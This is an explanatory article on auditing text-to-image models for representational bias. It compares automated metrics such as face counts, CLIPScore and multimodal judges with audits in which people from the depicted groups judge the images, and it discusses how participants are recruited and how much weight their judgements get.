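# Auditing text-to-image models with the people they depict: methods, findings and limits

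## What is being audited, and what counts as harm

A text-to-image model generates a picture from a written description, called the prompt. If someone types "a doctor talking to a child", the model returns what looks like a photograph of two people who have never existed. Such models came into wide use in 2022, when OpenAI released DALL-E 2 and Stability AI released Stable Diffusion. Their pictures now appear in advertisements, on websites and in training materials, and many of them show people. A picture of a person has to show some sex, age, skin colour, clothing and setting, even if the prompt mentioned none of these.

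An audit is a planned examination of a system's outputs to find and document harm. Most audits of text-to-image models count features of the images, such as how many of the doctors look like men or how many of the faces have dark skin. In a smaller group of studies, researchers ask affected participants, people who identify with the group an image is meant to depict, to judge the images.

### Where the default comes from

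A model learns from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures, mostly collected from the web. During training, software turns each caption into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text or an image, so that similar items have similar lists. The software then adds random noise to the picture (in most systems, to a compressed version of it), and the model estimates that noise using the caption's embedding. After enough rounds of estimation and correction, the model can generate a picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at each step, guided by the embedding of the user's prompt. *Image Generation Models* (Shirvani, 2026) describes this method, called diffusion, as a foundation of many modern systems. Different starting noise produces a different picture, so each prompt has a range of likely results.

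The spread depends heavily on what the training pictures show. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) used software to label some 200 million people in a public collection of about 400 million captioned images. About 42% looked like men and 35% like women. White people were the largest racial group, roughly four times as numerous as the next, although the software could not assign a race to more than half of the people. For a long list of social categories, the team then compared the share of women in the training pictures with the share in images generated by early versions of Stable Diffusion. A straight-line fit explained about 64% of the variation, which is a strong link but leaves about a third of the gender skew that simple counting doesn't account for. The same test for race was inconclusive because too few of the categories appeared often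 enough alongside non-white people.

Captions also leave things out unevenly. Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023), in *Marked Personas*, draw on the linguistic idea of markedness: writers tend to name a group only when it departs from the assumed norm. American texts typically mention white people without stating their race, but often label everyone else. The word "person" alone may therefore be attached mainly to pictures of white people. CLIP, a widely used model that embeds pictures and texts together, shows a trace of this. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) compared two captions for each face, "a photo of a person" and one that named the race. The neutral caption was the closer match for a third to just over half of white faces, depending on the photo collection. For Black and Asian faces, the caption naming the race was usually closer.

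Developers know how much captions matter, and many no longer use them unchanged. *Nucleus-Image* (2026), which describes a recent model, scores how well each web caption fits its picture and uses another model to rewrite those with middling scores. Outsiders can't easily tell whether this weakens the old patterns of naming or passes on the rewriting model's own.

A default is the kind of picture a model produces when the prompt leaves something open. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) gives the example of "a wedding cake", which may always come out tall, tiered and white. Defaults for people can be very narrow. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestrio (2026) generated 400 pictures for each of four neutral prompts on two commercial systems and classified the faces with software. GPT Image 1.5 drew men in 99.2% of its pictures for "a human being", while Gemini Flash 2.5 Image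 drew women in 99% of its pictures for "a person". The software classed about 96% of the faces from each system as white. For "someone", GPT Image 1.5 drew 72.5% women, although the word implies no more about gender than "a human being" does. Since the two systems lean in opposite directions on gender, their defaults can't both simply copy the web. The companies' choices of data and tuning presumably matter too.

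Model defaults also affect traits outside the usual demographic categories, such as attractiveness. Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, tested 27 generators with prompts that never mentioned looks. For all 23 generators with enough rated images, human raters found the faces more attractive than photographs of real people. On automated measures of attractiveness, faces from prompts for Nigerians scored lowest of the 14 groups tested.

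What a model draws by default can differ from what it can draw on request. In *DIMCIM*, Teotia, Ross and colleagues (2025) measured the two separately and found that larger models followed explicit requests better but produced less varied images when the prompt was vague. They tested objects such as refrigerators and dogs and deliberately left people out, so applying the finding to people is a guess, though a natural one. Still, the distinction makes "you can always ask for a woman surgeon" a weak answer to a complaint about defaults.

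Newer models aren't reliably less biased either. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) ran 20 occupations through four generations of Stable Diffusion and scored each generation by its average distance from an even split of men and women. The scores were 28.9, 31.5, 32.5 and 29.1 points, so the newest model tested was about as skewed as the oldest. *EmergencyBias* (2026) reports demographic skew in all seven of the more recent models it covers, though the size of the skew varied considerably. An auditor therefore has to name the model version and can't assume that its successor is better or worse.

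Many commercial products rewrite the prompt before it reaches the image model, and users usually can't switch this off. In *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) submitted 280 everyday prompts, such as "a living room", to three systems, first without a place and then for 31 pairings of language and place. The rewritten prompts for the United States were closest to the version with no country. For Swiss and Nordic settings, a few words such as "snow" and "chalet" appeared in most rewritten prompts whatever the subject, including politics and advertising.

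The researchers tested whether the rewriting causes the stereotyped pictures by giving original and rewritten prompts to two image models that have no rewriting step. Kangaroos and the outback became distinctive of the Australian pictures only with the rewritten prompts. Indian pictures had bindis with both kinds of prompt. The test covered mainly four English-speaking settings, so it shows that rewriting can cause stereotyped pictures, not that it always does. Someone who audits a product through its public website is therefore examining both the prompt rewriter and the image model.

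### From skew to harm

A lopsided set of pictures isn't necessarily harmful. In *I don't see myself represented here at all*, Ghosh, Lutz and Caliskan (2024) write that all human-made systems have biases, and that harm begins when those biases carry unjust stereotypes about people. They follow Barocas and colleagues (2017), who separated two broad kinds of harm. Allocational harm occurs when a system denies people a resource or an opportunity, as when hiring software rejects qualified applicants because of their sex. Representational harm lies in how a system depicts a group, even if nobody immediately loses a job or a loan.

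The two can overlap. In an experiment by Alvero and colleagues with 570 American adults, seeing AI-generated faces reduced other job candidates' chances of an interview. Participants who had seen profiles with generated faces later chose to interview 72.5% of a fixed set of candidates whom the experiment treated as real, compared with 77.4% for participants who had seen only ordinary photographs. The researchers had picked unusually attractive generated faces and tested one job in one session, so the size of the effect probably doesn't generalize far.

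Finer distinctions between harms usually rely on five categories from *On Measures of Biases and Harms in NLP* (Dev, Sheng and colleagues, 2021). The paper was written about language software, and Ghosh and colleagues applied its categories to images. In the table, the wheelchair example comes from Mack and colleagues (2024) and the erasure example from Balestrio; the other three are invented.

| Harm | Meaning | Example in pictures |
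|---|---|---|
| Stereotyping | An overgeneralised belief about someone's attributes, based on their group | "A disabled person" keeps coming back as someone in a wheelchair |
| Erasure | A lack of adequate representation of a group, intended or not | In 1,600 pictures for neutral prompts from Gemini Flash 2.5 Image, software classed no face as Black or Asian |
| Disparagement | Reinforcing the notion that a group has less value or deserves less respect | Farmers from one country look dirty and ragged, while the same prompt for another country gives neat ones |
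| Dehumanisation | Casting a group as "others" and removing signs of shared humanity, such as emotion or agency | A woman appears as a posed body with the face out of frame |
| Unequal quality of service | A system performs worse for some groups than for others | A laptop comes out correctly, a blind worker's braille display as a meaningless slab of keys |

Dev and colleagues intended these categories to overlap. In their account, dehumanisation always contributes to disparagement, but people can belittle a group without denying its humanity. The wheelchair pictures stereotype disabled people and also erase the many who don't use wheelchairs. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (2026) argues for treating erasure and quality of service as separate concepts, even though the two problems can be expected to occur together. For example, if the model can't draw a braille display, blind people at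 work will be missing from its pictures.

Dev and colleagues note that a demeaning output can hurt someone as soon as they see it, whereas stereotyping and erasure show mainly across many outputs. This matters when planning an audit, because a participant who looks at four pictures can recognise an insult in one of them but can't see that a group is missing from the next thousand. I think stereotypes are a partial exception, because participants have often already seen the same image for years in films and news reports, so one more example is enough for them to recognise it.

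The framework also simplifies by sorting groups into dominant and non-dominant. A participant from the majority group in Pakistan or China may be dominant at home but marginal in images from a model trained on the English-language web. Whether they report harm can depend on which comparison they have in mind.

### Who decides

Audits differ most in who makes the decisions. In an automated audit, researchers choose the prompts and the categories, and software assigns the labels. In a community-centred audit, researchers seek the community's views but still make the main decisions. In a participatory audit, participants also decide what to test, how to test it, or what counts as harm.

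Community-centred and participatory studies are easy to confuse. In one of the best-known studies, *AI's Regimes of Representation*, Qadri, Shelby and colleagues (2023) held focus groups with 36 people who knew Pakistan, India or Bangladesh well. The participants proposed prompts and discussed the resulting pictures at length, which many authors would have called participatory. But the researchers combined and reworded the proposals, generated the images beforehand for reasons of time and safety, and chose which ones to show. They acknowledge with unusual frankness that they "remained arbiters of shown images", and for that reason they describe the study as community-centred and not participatory.

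Researchers who preselect the images can filter out a harm they don't recognise, and neither they nor the participants will know. But preselection also lets several participants judge the same images and spares them the worst ones.

*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), drawing on earlier work about data labellers, applies a stricter test of participation. People must have authority over how the problem is framed, and rating pictures on scales defined by researchers is not enough. Organisations of disabled people in Kenya and the United States first assembled photographs of themselves to work out how they wished to appear, and a lead from each community then rated generated images against that standard. The researchers still chose the image generators and removed pictures of deformed bodies before the raters could see them. *Going PLACES*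 (2026) divides control differently. People in the Global South wrote innocent-looking prompts to try to draw harmful pictures out of a model, and said what the harm was. The researchers then used a language model to look for patterns in the answers and borrowed some of their categories from an existing taxonomy.

Studies can be participatory to different degrees, so the label is less informative than knowing who wrote the prompts, picked the pictures, named the harms and sorted the answers.

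### A short history, and the question it leaves

The first bias studies, in 2022 and 2023, relied mostly on counts and scores that researchers designed themselves. Bianchi and colleagues examined occupational stereotypes in DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, and Luccioni and colleagues covered 150 occupations. Ghosh and Caliskan found that Stable Diffusion's pictures of "a person" most resembled light-skinned Western men. In 2023 Qadri and colleagues objected that metrics researchers fix in advance may rest on a crude idea of harm, and they ran focus groups as an early alternative. Interviews followed in 2024, including 14 that Ghosh and colleagues held with Stable Diffusion users. Researchers and cultural experts jointly developed the method behind *Back to the Communities* (2025), on the premise that members of a culture are the best judges of how it is depicted. By November 2026 the Community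 Scorers project had trained software to predict a community's own ratings. Researchers still use their own counts and scores, which provide most of the evidence about current models.

Automated measures and human raters can disagree about how a model has changed. Alvero and colleagues compared the attractiveness of Midjourney's faces with that of real photographs. Between versions 6 and 8, the gap shrank from 0.88 to 0.36 standard deviations on their automated measures, but grew from 0.97 to 1.62 points on a seven-point scale when people rated the faces. Those raters were American adults in general, not people judging pictures of their own group, and attractiveness is fairly simple to rate compared with whether a scene looks like home or like a tourist brochure.

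Urman and colleagues measured thousands of rewritten prompts but declined to specify what a good depiction of Finland or Egypt would contain. They wrote that this requires engagement with the people represented. But fourteen participants, or even a few dozen, cannot represent a whole country. What do affected participants notice that scores don't measure, and how much can anyone conclude from what they say?

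## What automated bias metrics measure and what they leave out

Software can score thousands of images in the time it takes to arrange one interview, so the case for involving people depends on what the scores miss. Researchers commonly use four methods: counting the people in the images by apparent gender or skin tone, comparing images with other images, comparing images with text, and using a multimodal judge (a language model that can read images) to rate them in place of a person.

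### Counting people

A count-based bias metric starts with a prompt that doesn't specify the trait being measured, such as "a nurse" when the trait is gender. The auditor generates many images from the prompt, uses a face detector to find the faces and a classifier to label each one, then compares the share of each label with a reference. Since a generated person has no gender of their own, the label only records how the classifier categorized the face's appearance.

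Early studies often compared generated images with labour statistics, as Bianchi and colleagues did in 2023 with Stable Diffusion's pictures of workers. *The Male CEO and the Female Assistant* (Wan and Chang, 2024) reports that every flight attendant in those pictures looked like a woman, although a minority of real flight attendants are men. Newer models still show strong occupational skews. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (Contreras, 2025) found men in 93.0% of images for jobs that people associate with men.

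The result of a bias audit can depend on the reference used. For jobs associated with women, the models in Contreras's study drew men 22.5% of the time, which is heavily skewed compared with an even split. But men hold on average only 17.0% of those jobs in the United States, so the pictures showed slightly too many men compared with the workforce. For jobs associated with men, men made up 81.1% of the workforce, and the models drew men even more often than that, so they overrepresented men by either standard. Software cannot determine whether pictures should match the world as it is or show an even split, so an auditor has to decide.

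Counting also depends on the classifier labeling faces correctly. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) gives the reported accuracy of FairFace, a popular classifier, as 97% for gender, 90% for race and 73% for age. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön (2026), in *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation*, tested FairFace on 1,832 generated faces and measured 99.7% for gender and 95.7% for race. DeepFace, another common classifier, reached 92.7% for gender and 87.7% for race.

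The correct labels for the accuracy test came from the prompts, so any face generated from "a group of three Black women" counted as a Black woman. That prompt probably produces faces that most viewers would classify immediately, so accuracy may be lower on faces generated from "a person". Balestri's finding that about 96% of default faces look white relies on DeepFace's classifications. Errors on the scale found in the test could shift that figure by several points, but could hardly make a balanced set look almost entirely white.

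Measuring skin tone takes more steps. Balestri first corrected each image for coloured lighting, using the background as a guide, and masked out the eyes, eyebrows, nostrils and lips. Software then grouped the remaining skin pixels by colour, averaged the largest groups and matched the result to the nearest shade on standard scales, including the ten-shade Monk Skin Tone scale. The models often showed women wearing blush, which these steps did not remove. The blush made their skin measure as darker, so it may account for some of the difference Balestri found between women and men.

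### Comparing embeddings

Cosine similarity requires no labels. The auditor needs two sets of images and a model that turns each image into an embedding. For two embeddings a and b, the formula is:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity compares two embeddings, which are lists of numbers, using a fraction. The top is the sum of the products of the numbers in matching positions. The bottom is the product of the two lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. For the toy embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top is 12 + 12 = 24 and the bottom is 5 × 5 = 25, so the similarity is 0.96. Two lists that point in the same direction score 1, and two at right angles score 0. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same.

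An auditor might look for a default by comparing images of "a person" with images of "a man" and "a woman". If the average similarity is 0.82 to the men and 0.74 to the women, the default leans male. Ghosh and Caliskan used this kind of comparison for their 2023 finding about "a person", and similarity scores appear again in the 2024 interview study. In *Stable Bias* (2023), Luccioni and colleagues also compared images by overall resemblance, which let them study occupations without assigning a gender or race to each face.

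The method assumes that images with similar embeddings look similar to people. Hall, Bell and colleagues (2024) tested this as part of *Towards Geographic Inclusion in the Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models*, a study with more than 65,000 annotations from people in Africa, Europe and Southeast Asia. Annotators saw a reference picture of an everyday object, such as a car or a cooking pot, and chose which of two other pictures showed the more similar object. Their choices matched the embeddings little more often than chance when both candidates were about equally far from the reference in the embedding space, but almost always when one was much closer. Embeddings from CLIP and DINOv2 matched people's choices better than those from the older Inceptionv3.

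Small differences in similarity between pictures of objects therefore deserve little weight. The study didn't test pictures of people, so this may not apply to them. A similarity score also combines everything in the frame, so an auditor can't tell from the score alone whether two pictures are similar because of the faces, the clothes or the wallpaper.

CLIPScore applies the same formula to an image and a text. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, introduced it to check captions written for photographs. With c as the embedding of the text and v as that of the image, the score is:

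CLIPScore(c, v) = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

The second part replaces any negative similarity with zero. Hessel and colleagues saw similarities between about 0 and 0.4, so they multiplied by 2.5 to spread the scores over a range from 0 to 1. A similarity of 0.30 becomes a score of 0.75. On photo captions, CLIPScore agreed with human ratings better than earlier metrics that needed human-written reference captions. It did less well on news captions, which call for background knowledge.

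Auditors of text-to-image models use the prompt in place of the caption. Much of the metric's appeal is that they need nothing else, but they have to assume that CLIP has learned the right links between words and pictures and that the prompt includes everything important about the picture. The metric works well for checking whether an object is present. Hall and colleagues found that when the score was above a threshold of 0.21 to 0.25, the object was consistently in the picture, wherever the annotator lived. But if the prompt is "a doctor", the score isn't designed to measure how the doctor's colleagues treat her.

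### Asking a multimodal judge

A multimodal judge takes an image and a question, sometimes with a rubric or reference images. It returns a score or an answer, often with a written reason. The auditor assumes the judge can detect the relevant detail and has enough information about the subject.

Automated labels can closely match human ones when the question is simple. Contreras, whose company Aymara makes the evaluation software, asked an automated judge whether the person in each picture was a man. Its answers matched those of one human rater for 135 of 140 images, and most disagreements involved ambiguous cues such as a hidden face. But when Wan and Chang tried an older question-answering model on pictures of two people, its gender labels showed almost no agreement with people's.

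Automated judges need more knowledge to answer cultural questions. In *CuRe* (2025), Gemini 2.0 Flash needed real reference pictures to rate cultural representativeness reliably, and it invented cultural details, often about regions in the Global South. Newer judges may well do better, but an auditor should test them on the culture in question.

### One hundred doctors

Suppose an auditor generates 100 images of "a hospital doctor". In 50 of them, the figure nearest the camera is a man who is alone. In the other 50, it is a woman. The classifier labels every face correctly. The model passes the test for gender balance because half the doctors are women.

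Now look at the 50 pictures of women. In ten of them, the woman is alone and treating a patient who is out of frame. In the other 40 she is holding a tray or a clipboard for a male doctor, who does the treating. The result depends on the counting rule:

| What the auditor counts | Women | Men | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nearest face in each image | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Every face | 50 | 90 | 36% |
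| Only images without both a woman and a man | 10 | 50 | 17% |
| The person in charge | 10 | 90 | 10% |

Real audits use rules like these. Balestri analysed only the largest face in each picture. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, discarded every image that showed at least one man and one woman. That is a sensible way to get one clear label per image, but in this example it would remove the 40 pictures in which the women assist. The auditor could at least tell from the 17% that there is a problem, but not what the women are doing.

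The example is invented, but studies have found similar patterns. In *The Digital Mirror* (2025), women made up 42% of the academics in images generated by a model called Ideogram, which sounds fairly balanced, but they were 30% of the professors and 55% of the students.

Wan and Chang found a larger reversal in DALL-E 3. They scored its pictures from −100 (everyone goes against the gender stereotype for their job) to 100 (everyone fits it). Pictures of one person scored 10 overall, a misleading average of 50 for jobs associated with women and −30 for jobs associated with men. When the prompt asked for two people, one in each kind of job, the score rose to 47. When the scores are converted to shares, DALL-E 3 drew men in about 35% of single portraits for jobs associated with men, but in about 75% of cases when the prompt included the second person, a shift that an audit of single portraits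 would have missed.

### Why a metric misses a harm

In the doctors example, nobody had defined a category for the person in charge. Similarly, FairFace sorts faces into male and female, so a count based on it can't show that non-binary people are missing. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön left out FairFace's Middle Eastern and Latino categories because earlier work had found that classifiers often confuse them with other categories.

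An auditor can fix a missing category by adding it. For example, some methods for reducing bias balance the overall totals by making everyone within a picture more alike, so they would score well on a simple count. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön therefore also measured the variety within each picture. But somebody has to notice the gap first. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, recommend defining a concept separately from building the instrument that scores it, partly so that people without technical training can object to the definition.

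A metric can also have the right category but assess the picture incorrectly, sometimes because it learned the same stereotype as the model under audit. *Gender Biases in Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Image Captioning* (2023) tested how well CLIPScore distinguished good captions from bad ones for pictures of men and of women, and found gender bias for more than half of the words tested. Hall and colleagues scored pictures against texts that named a region. Generated pictures of Africa and Southeast Asia, which tended to be heavily stereotyped, could score two to five points higher than generated pictures of Europe or real photographs. An auditor who took a high score as a sign of good representation would therefore have favored stereotyped pictures.

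Alsudais (2025), in *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, asked DALL-E 3 for a couple cooking at home in each of 208 countries. Someone wore traditional dress in 110 of the pictures, though the prompt hadn't mentioned it. Those pictures averaged a CLIP similarity to the prompt of 31.51, compared with 29.95 for the rest, on a scale where a perfect match is 100. CLIP may associate nationality with traditional dress, but something else about the pictures may have raised their scores, because a gap of similar size remained when Alsudais scored the same pictures against a caption that named no country. Pictures of people playing soccer showed no consistent gap.

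Auditors can also fix misreadings by checking the instrument against people's judgements and then correcting or replacing it, but the fix can have side effects. Girrbach and colleagues cropped each picture to a single person before asking a model for that person's gender, so that a background such as a kitchen or garage couldn't influence the answer. The labels were almost always right on a set that people had checked. But the cropped pictures no longer show who is assisting whom.

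Some harms depend on where an image appears and who is looking, so they can't be detected from the image alone. A picture of a woman cooking over an open fire might be welcome in a family's recipe book and insulting in an advertisement for foreign aid. In *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025) borrow an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A "thin" description of a wink records that one eye closed, while a "thick" one explains what the wink meant to the people involved. They argue that most current metrics are thin. They would keep these metrics, which work for what is physically visible, and add thick evaluation.

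Hall and colleagues provide some evidence that whether a generated picture seems typical of a region depends on the viewer. Their annotators often disagreed, and people from elsewhere tended to accept rural scenes and rudimentary buildings as typical of Africa or Southeast Asia more readily than people who lived there. When the two groups disagree about the same picture, no single score can match both, even if it comes from a more accurate classifier. Software can learn to predict one group's reactions, as in the Community Scorers project, but only after people in that group have supplied ratings.

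### How closely metrics agree with people

*CulturalFrames* (Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025) compared metrics with human judgments on a larger scale. The team used a language model to write prompts from an educational website's statements about greetings, etiquette, religion, family life and important dates in ten countries. They kept the 983 prompts that passed automatic checks and that at least two of three people who knew the culture approved. GPT-Image, Imagen 3, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Flux generated 3,637 images from these prompts.

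Three raters, nearly always people who had grown up in the country and still lived there, scored how well each image matched its prompt. They also said whether any faults were in elements the prompt stated or only implied. For example, a picture of a Hindu wedding with no sacred fire or priest lacks elements the prompt implied. Raters gave less than full marks 44% of the time. In about half of those cases, the faults were only in stated elements, in 31% only in implied ones, and in 18% in both.

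The team then checked whether six metrics ranked the images in the same order as the raters did for prompt match and overall quality, and added a seventh metric for image quality. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation. On prompt match, the best two metrics were UnifiedReward (0.31) and VIEScore (0.30), which both use models that process images. CLIPScore consistently did worse. Every metric did poorly on image quality.

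Nayak and colleagues correctly conclude that metrics correlate poorly with human judgement, but the correlation between human raters was only 0.38, and the best metrics were not far below that. Low agreement among raters also limits how closely any metric can match their judgements.

VIEScore, which ran on GPT-4o, also gives a written explanation for each score, and these explanations are more worrying than the scores. Four language models compared them with the raters' complaints and rated the overlap 2.19 out of 5 on average. An auditor who relied on the explanations to learn what is wrong with a picture, and not just how it ranks, would often get the wrong answer.

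Raters flagged 10% to 16% of each model's images as stereotypical, but the team didn't test the metrics against those flags. The flags correlated only weakly with the raters' overall marks (−0.21), so a metric could reproduce those marks well and still miss most of the stereotypes. Raters also saw only one image per model for each prompt, so they couldn't spot a stereotype that shows only when it recurs across images.

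Better instructions and training help somewhat. When the team gave VIEScore the guidelines written for the human raters, its correlation for prompt match rose from 0.30 to 0.32. UnifiedReward, which was trained on human preferences, reached 0.31, compared with 0.17 for the model it was built from. Stronger judges have appeared since, so higher correlations are probably possible.

### When a count is enough

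Girrbach and colleagues analysed almost 2.3 million images for 3,217 prompts, far more than any group of participants could look at. They found that, averaged over five models, women appeared in about 88% of the usable pictures of baby care and about 3% of those of lawn mowing. Interviews can reveal that a stereotype exists and why it hurts, but they can't measure how often a model produces it.

Large numbers of images also make comparisons possible. A share near 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way with 100 images, and about two and a half with the 1,600 that Balestri generated for each system. Contreras had at most 75 images per model, so the gap between 46.7% men for Runway's Gen-4 and 52.0% for Google's Imagen 4 could easily be due to chance. Classifier errors add to this uncertainty, and generating more images doesn't remove them.

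An auditor who keeps the prompts, settings and classifier fixed can repeat a count on each new version of a model. This is the right way to check, for example, whether a new version still draws nearly all surgeons as men. Interviews would add little, because the auditor already knows what to look for and the answer is visible in the images.

An audit needs people from the depicted group when the auditor can't say in advance what a bad picture would look like, or when group members and outsiders may read the same picture differently. This applies to most questions about culture, disability or dignity. If participants point to something visible, such as women always being shown as assistants, the auditor can add it as a category and count how often it occurs.

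## Choosing the participants, the prompts and the images

An auditor who involves people from the depicted group must decide whom to recruit, how much weight to give their judgement, which prompts to use and which of the resulting images to show them.

### Who takes part

Crowdworkers, who do short paid tasks through an online platform, are the quickest people to recruit. Ghosh and colleagues collected 133 valid responses on the platform Prolific in October and November 2023. A crowd can also be large enough for researchers to compare groups of raters. For *Whose view of safety?*, a large, demographically varied pool of people gave feedback on the images for 1,000 prompts.

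Platforms use a screening form to find workers with relevant experience. In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) tested how much this helps, using short written posts instead of images. They asked 104 Prolific workers in the United States and Canada to rate the harm of ambiguous posts about immigration, religion or gender on a five-point scale. Half of the workers had direct experience of the topic, according to their screening answers. These workers found the posts more relevant to their own lives (3.38 out of 5, against 2.97 for the others) but didn't rate them as more harmful. The form also misclassified some workers, since seven of the 52 it had classed as lacking direct experience said that they had it.

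Asking people about their experience made more difference than screening for it. Before rating anything, some of the workers read about a local dispute and then talked briefly with a language model about their own lives. Their harm ratings averaged 3.12, against 2.78 for workers who went straight to the posts, and they agreed with each other less. They may have inferred from the conversation which answers the researchers wanted. Munir and colleagues treat the lower agreement as evidence against this, but agreement would also fall if only some workers made that inference. The researchers had also picked posts on which a reader's background should matter most, so the effect is probably smaller on ordinary material. An auditor should at least record what participants talked about before they saw the first image.

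For interviews and workshops, researchers usually recruit individuals for their lived experience. Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, worked with 10 blind or low-vision people in Britain, 9 people from Tamil Nadu and 8 from Kerala. They chose these communities because members of the research team belonged to them, and found participants through the team's networks. This makes it easier to build trust and understand what participants mean, but researchers' contacts tend to be similar to the researchers themselves.

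The third option is to work through an organisation. A disability group or a cultural association can reach people who would never answer a researcher's advertisement, and can still press for changes after the study ends. The Community Scorers project did this. However, an organisation's leaders may not share its members' views. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) recommends stating openly when an intermediary speaks for a group, so that nobody confuses "proxy participation" with the involvement of the people themselves.

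Institutions can also recruit participants without speaking for them. For *Going PLACES*, universities in India, Nigeria and Ghana each recruited up to 200 students and up to 15 members of staff. The staff supervised the students daily and checked their submissions, including what they wrote about each harm. This probably improved the data's quality, but a student may be reluctant to insist that an image is harmful if a teacher doesn't see the harm.

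### How recruitment skews the group

Purposive sampling means choosing participants for their relevant knowledge or experience, not at random. It suits an audit because a random sample of the public would contain few people who know how to hold a guide cane or what belongs at a Bengali wedding. The drawback is that who takes part also depends on how people hear about the study.

Qadri and colleagues advertised through academic mailing lists, cultural institutions and their own professional networks in South Asia. They received 219 replies and excluded spam and replies from people who knew a country only as tourists or who worked for major technology firms. They invited 52 people, and 36 took part. Of these, 17 were academic researchers and 9 worked in museums, the arts or similar fields. The other 10 contributed lived experience and did not necessarily have a professional background in culture.

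Language accounts for part of this skew. Ghosh and colleagues, Qadri and colleagues and Johnson and colleagues all worked in English. In South Asia, fluent English usually goes with more schooling and a higher income, and Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that their participants may be mostly upper-class and urban. A rickshaw driver in Dhaka is therefore more likely to be depicted in the images than to join the focus group, and the people judging whether an image insults him may never have done his job.

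Online sessions also exclude people who lack a decent connection or somewhere private to talk. *Going PLACES* reduced this problem by holding events in person and choosing cities such as Mangalore and Kano over capitals and major hubs, although its participants were still university students. Some participants in Nigeria and Ghana received internet data as an incentive.

Living abroad has less obvious effects. Qadri and colleagues accepted people from the South Asian diaspora, and Johnson and colleagues accepted former residents of the two Indian states. Someone who has lived abroad for years has probably often seen the foreign stereotype of home and may spot it immediately, but may also judge a picture of a street in Chennai by how it looked 20 years ago. Auditors can quickly ask participants when they last lived in the place depicted, then check whether current residents and people living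 abroad see different problems.

Recruiting more people by the same route doesn't correct any of this. An auditor who wants a wider group has to pay for an interpreter, offer telephone or in-person sessions, or set aside places for people the first round missed. Publishing the numbers at each stage, as Qadri and colleagues did, at least lets readers see who dropped out.

### How much their judgement counts

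Suppose a participant from Kerala rejects a picture of a Kasavu saree, an off-white garment with a gold border, but the auditor sees nothing wrong with the picture. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) is about training language models on people's ratings, but the distinction it draws also gives three ways the auditor could respond.

Under the extension model, participants apply the designers' own standard to cases the designers have no time to judge, and the auditor can overrule anyone who departs from it. Under the evidence model, a participant may know something the auditor doesn't, so their objection is a reason to believe the image is wrong. Under the authority model, the participant has the right to decide, so their objection is a reason to act even if the auditor remains unconvinced.

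An audit can gather evidence about facts or about what a community wants, and Coyne shows that these call for different methods. Whether a Kasavu saree has a gold border is a fact, so the auditor needs people who know sarees and can treat their agreement as a good sign. How people in Kerala would like to see the saree in advertisements is a preference, so the auditor needs either a representative sample or people who can judge local opinion well, and disagreement is part of the finding. For instance, blind participants in the study by Johnson and colleagues disagreed about whether a guide cane could have red reflective tape, and averaging their answers would have hidden a real difference in what they wanted.

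Authority is much harder to establish. Coyne argues that being a rater doesn't by itself give a person authority. The group has to be a random or representative selection from the population, a kind of "mini-legislature", and the designers have to accept its decisions as binding. A dozen people from the researchers' networks don't meet the first condition, and auditors who don't control the model can't meet the second. Ghosh and colleagues avoided claiming that their participants represented a whole culture or community, as did Johnson and colleagues, and both studies fit the evidence model best.

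People may have a claim over pictures of their own group that ordinary raters don't have, regardless of how researchers recruited the participants. Coyne lists fairness among the possible sources of authority. Such a claim might give participants a right to object, but an auditor can't use it to decide between two participants who want opposite things.

The wording of the question should match the role participants have in the audit. "Does this fit our definition of a stereotype?" asks them to apply the auditor's standard. "Given what you know, is this saree right?" asks them for evidence, and "Should the system be able to produce this picture?" comes closer to letting them decide. Coyne warns that if instructions only ask whether something is harmful, some people will answer for themselves, some will guess what most people think and some will guess what the researchers want. The auditor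 can't tell these answers apart afterwards.

Participants can also influence more than the rating of each picture. *Reimagining Data Work* (2026) divides annotation into seven activities: defining the labels, designing the interface, selecting the data, applying the labels, resolving disagreements, shaping later uses of the data and planning the workflow. Most raters only apply the labels. Annotation becomes more participatory as they gain influence over the other six activities, although people should be free to choose how much they take on.

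A study in Hawai'i shows what can result from giving them such influence. For *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026) held four one-hour workshops with 22 educators at two public elementary schools on O'ahu, where the curriculum must include Hawaiian language and culture. The educators first discussed examples from ChatGPT and Gemini: a mathematics puzzle about picking pineapples, a chat with a simulated Captain Cook, and pictures of a modern classroom and of an *'ohe kāpala*, a carved bamboo stamp for decorating cloth. Then they sketched tools to help them find problems in such output themselves.

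Participants proposed tools that would trace the sources behind an answer, show whose perspectives it included or left out, and flag problematic content. Researchers could have thought of these tools on their own, but they probably wouldn't have designed the first one to trace an author's teachers. Participants in one workshop wanted to know who had taught the author of a source, and who had taught that teacher, because a Hawaiian story or proverb often has no single correct version to check against. An ordinary citation tool wouldn't include that information.

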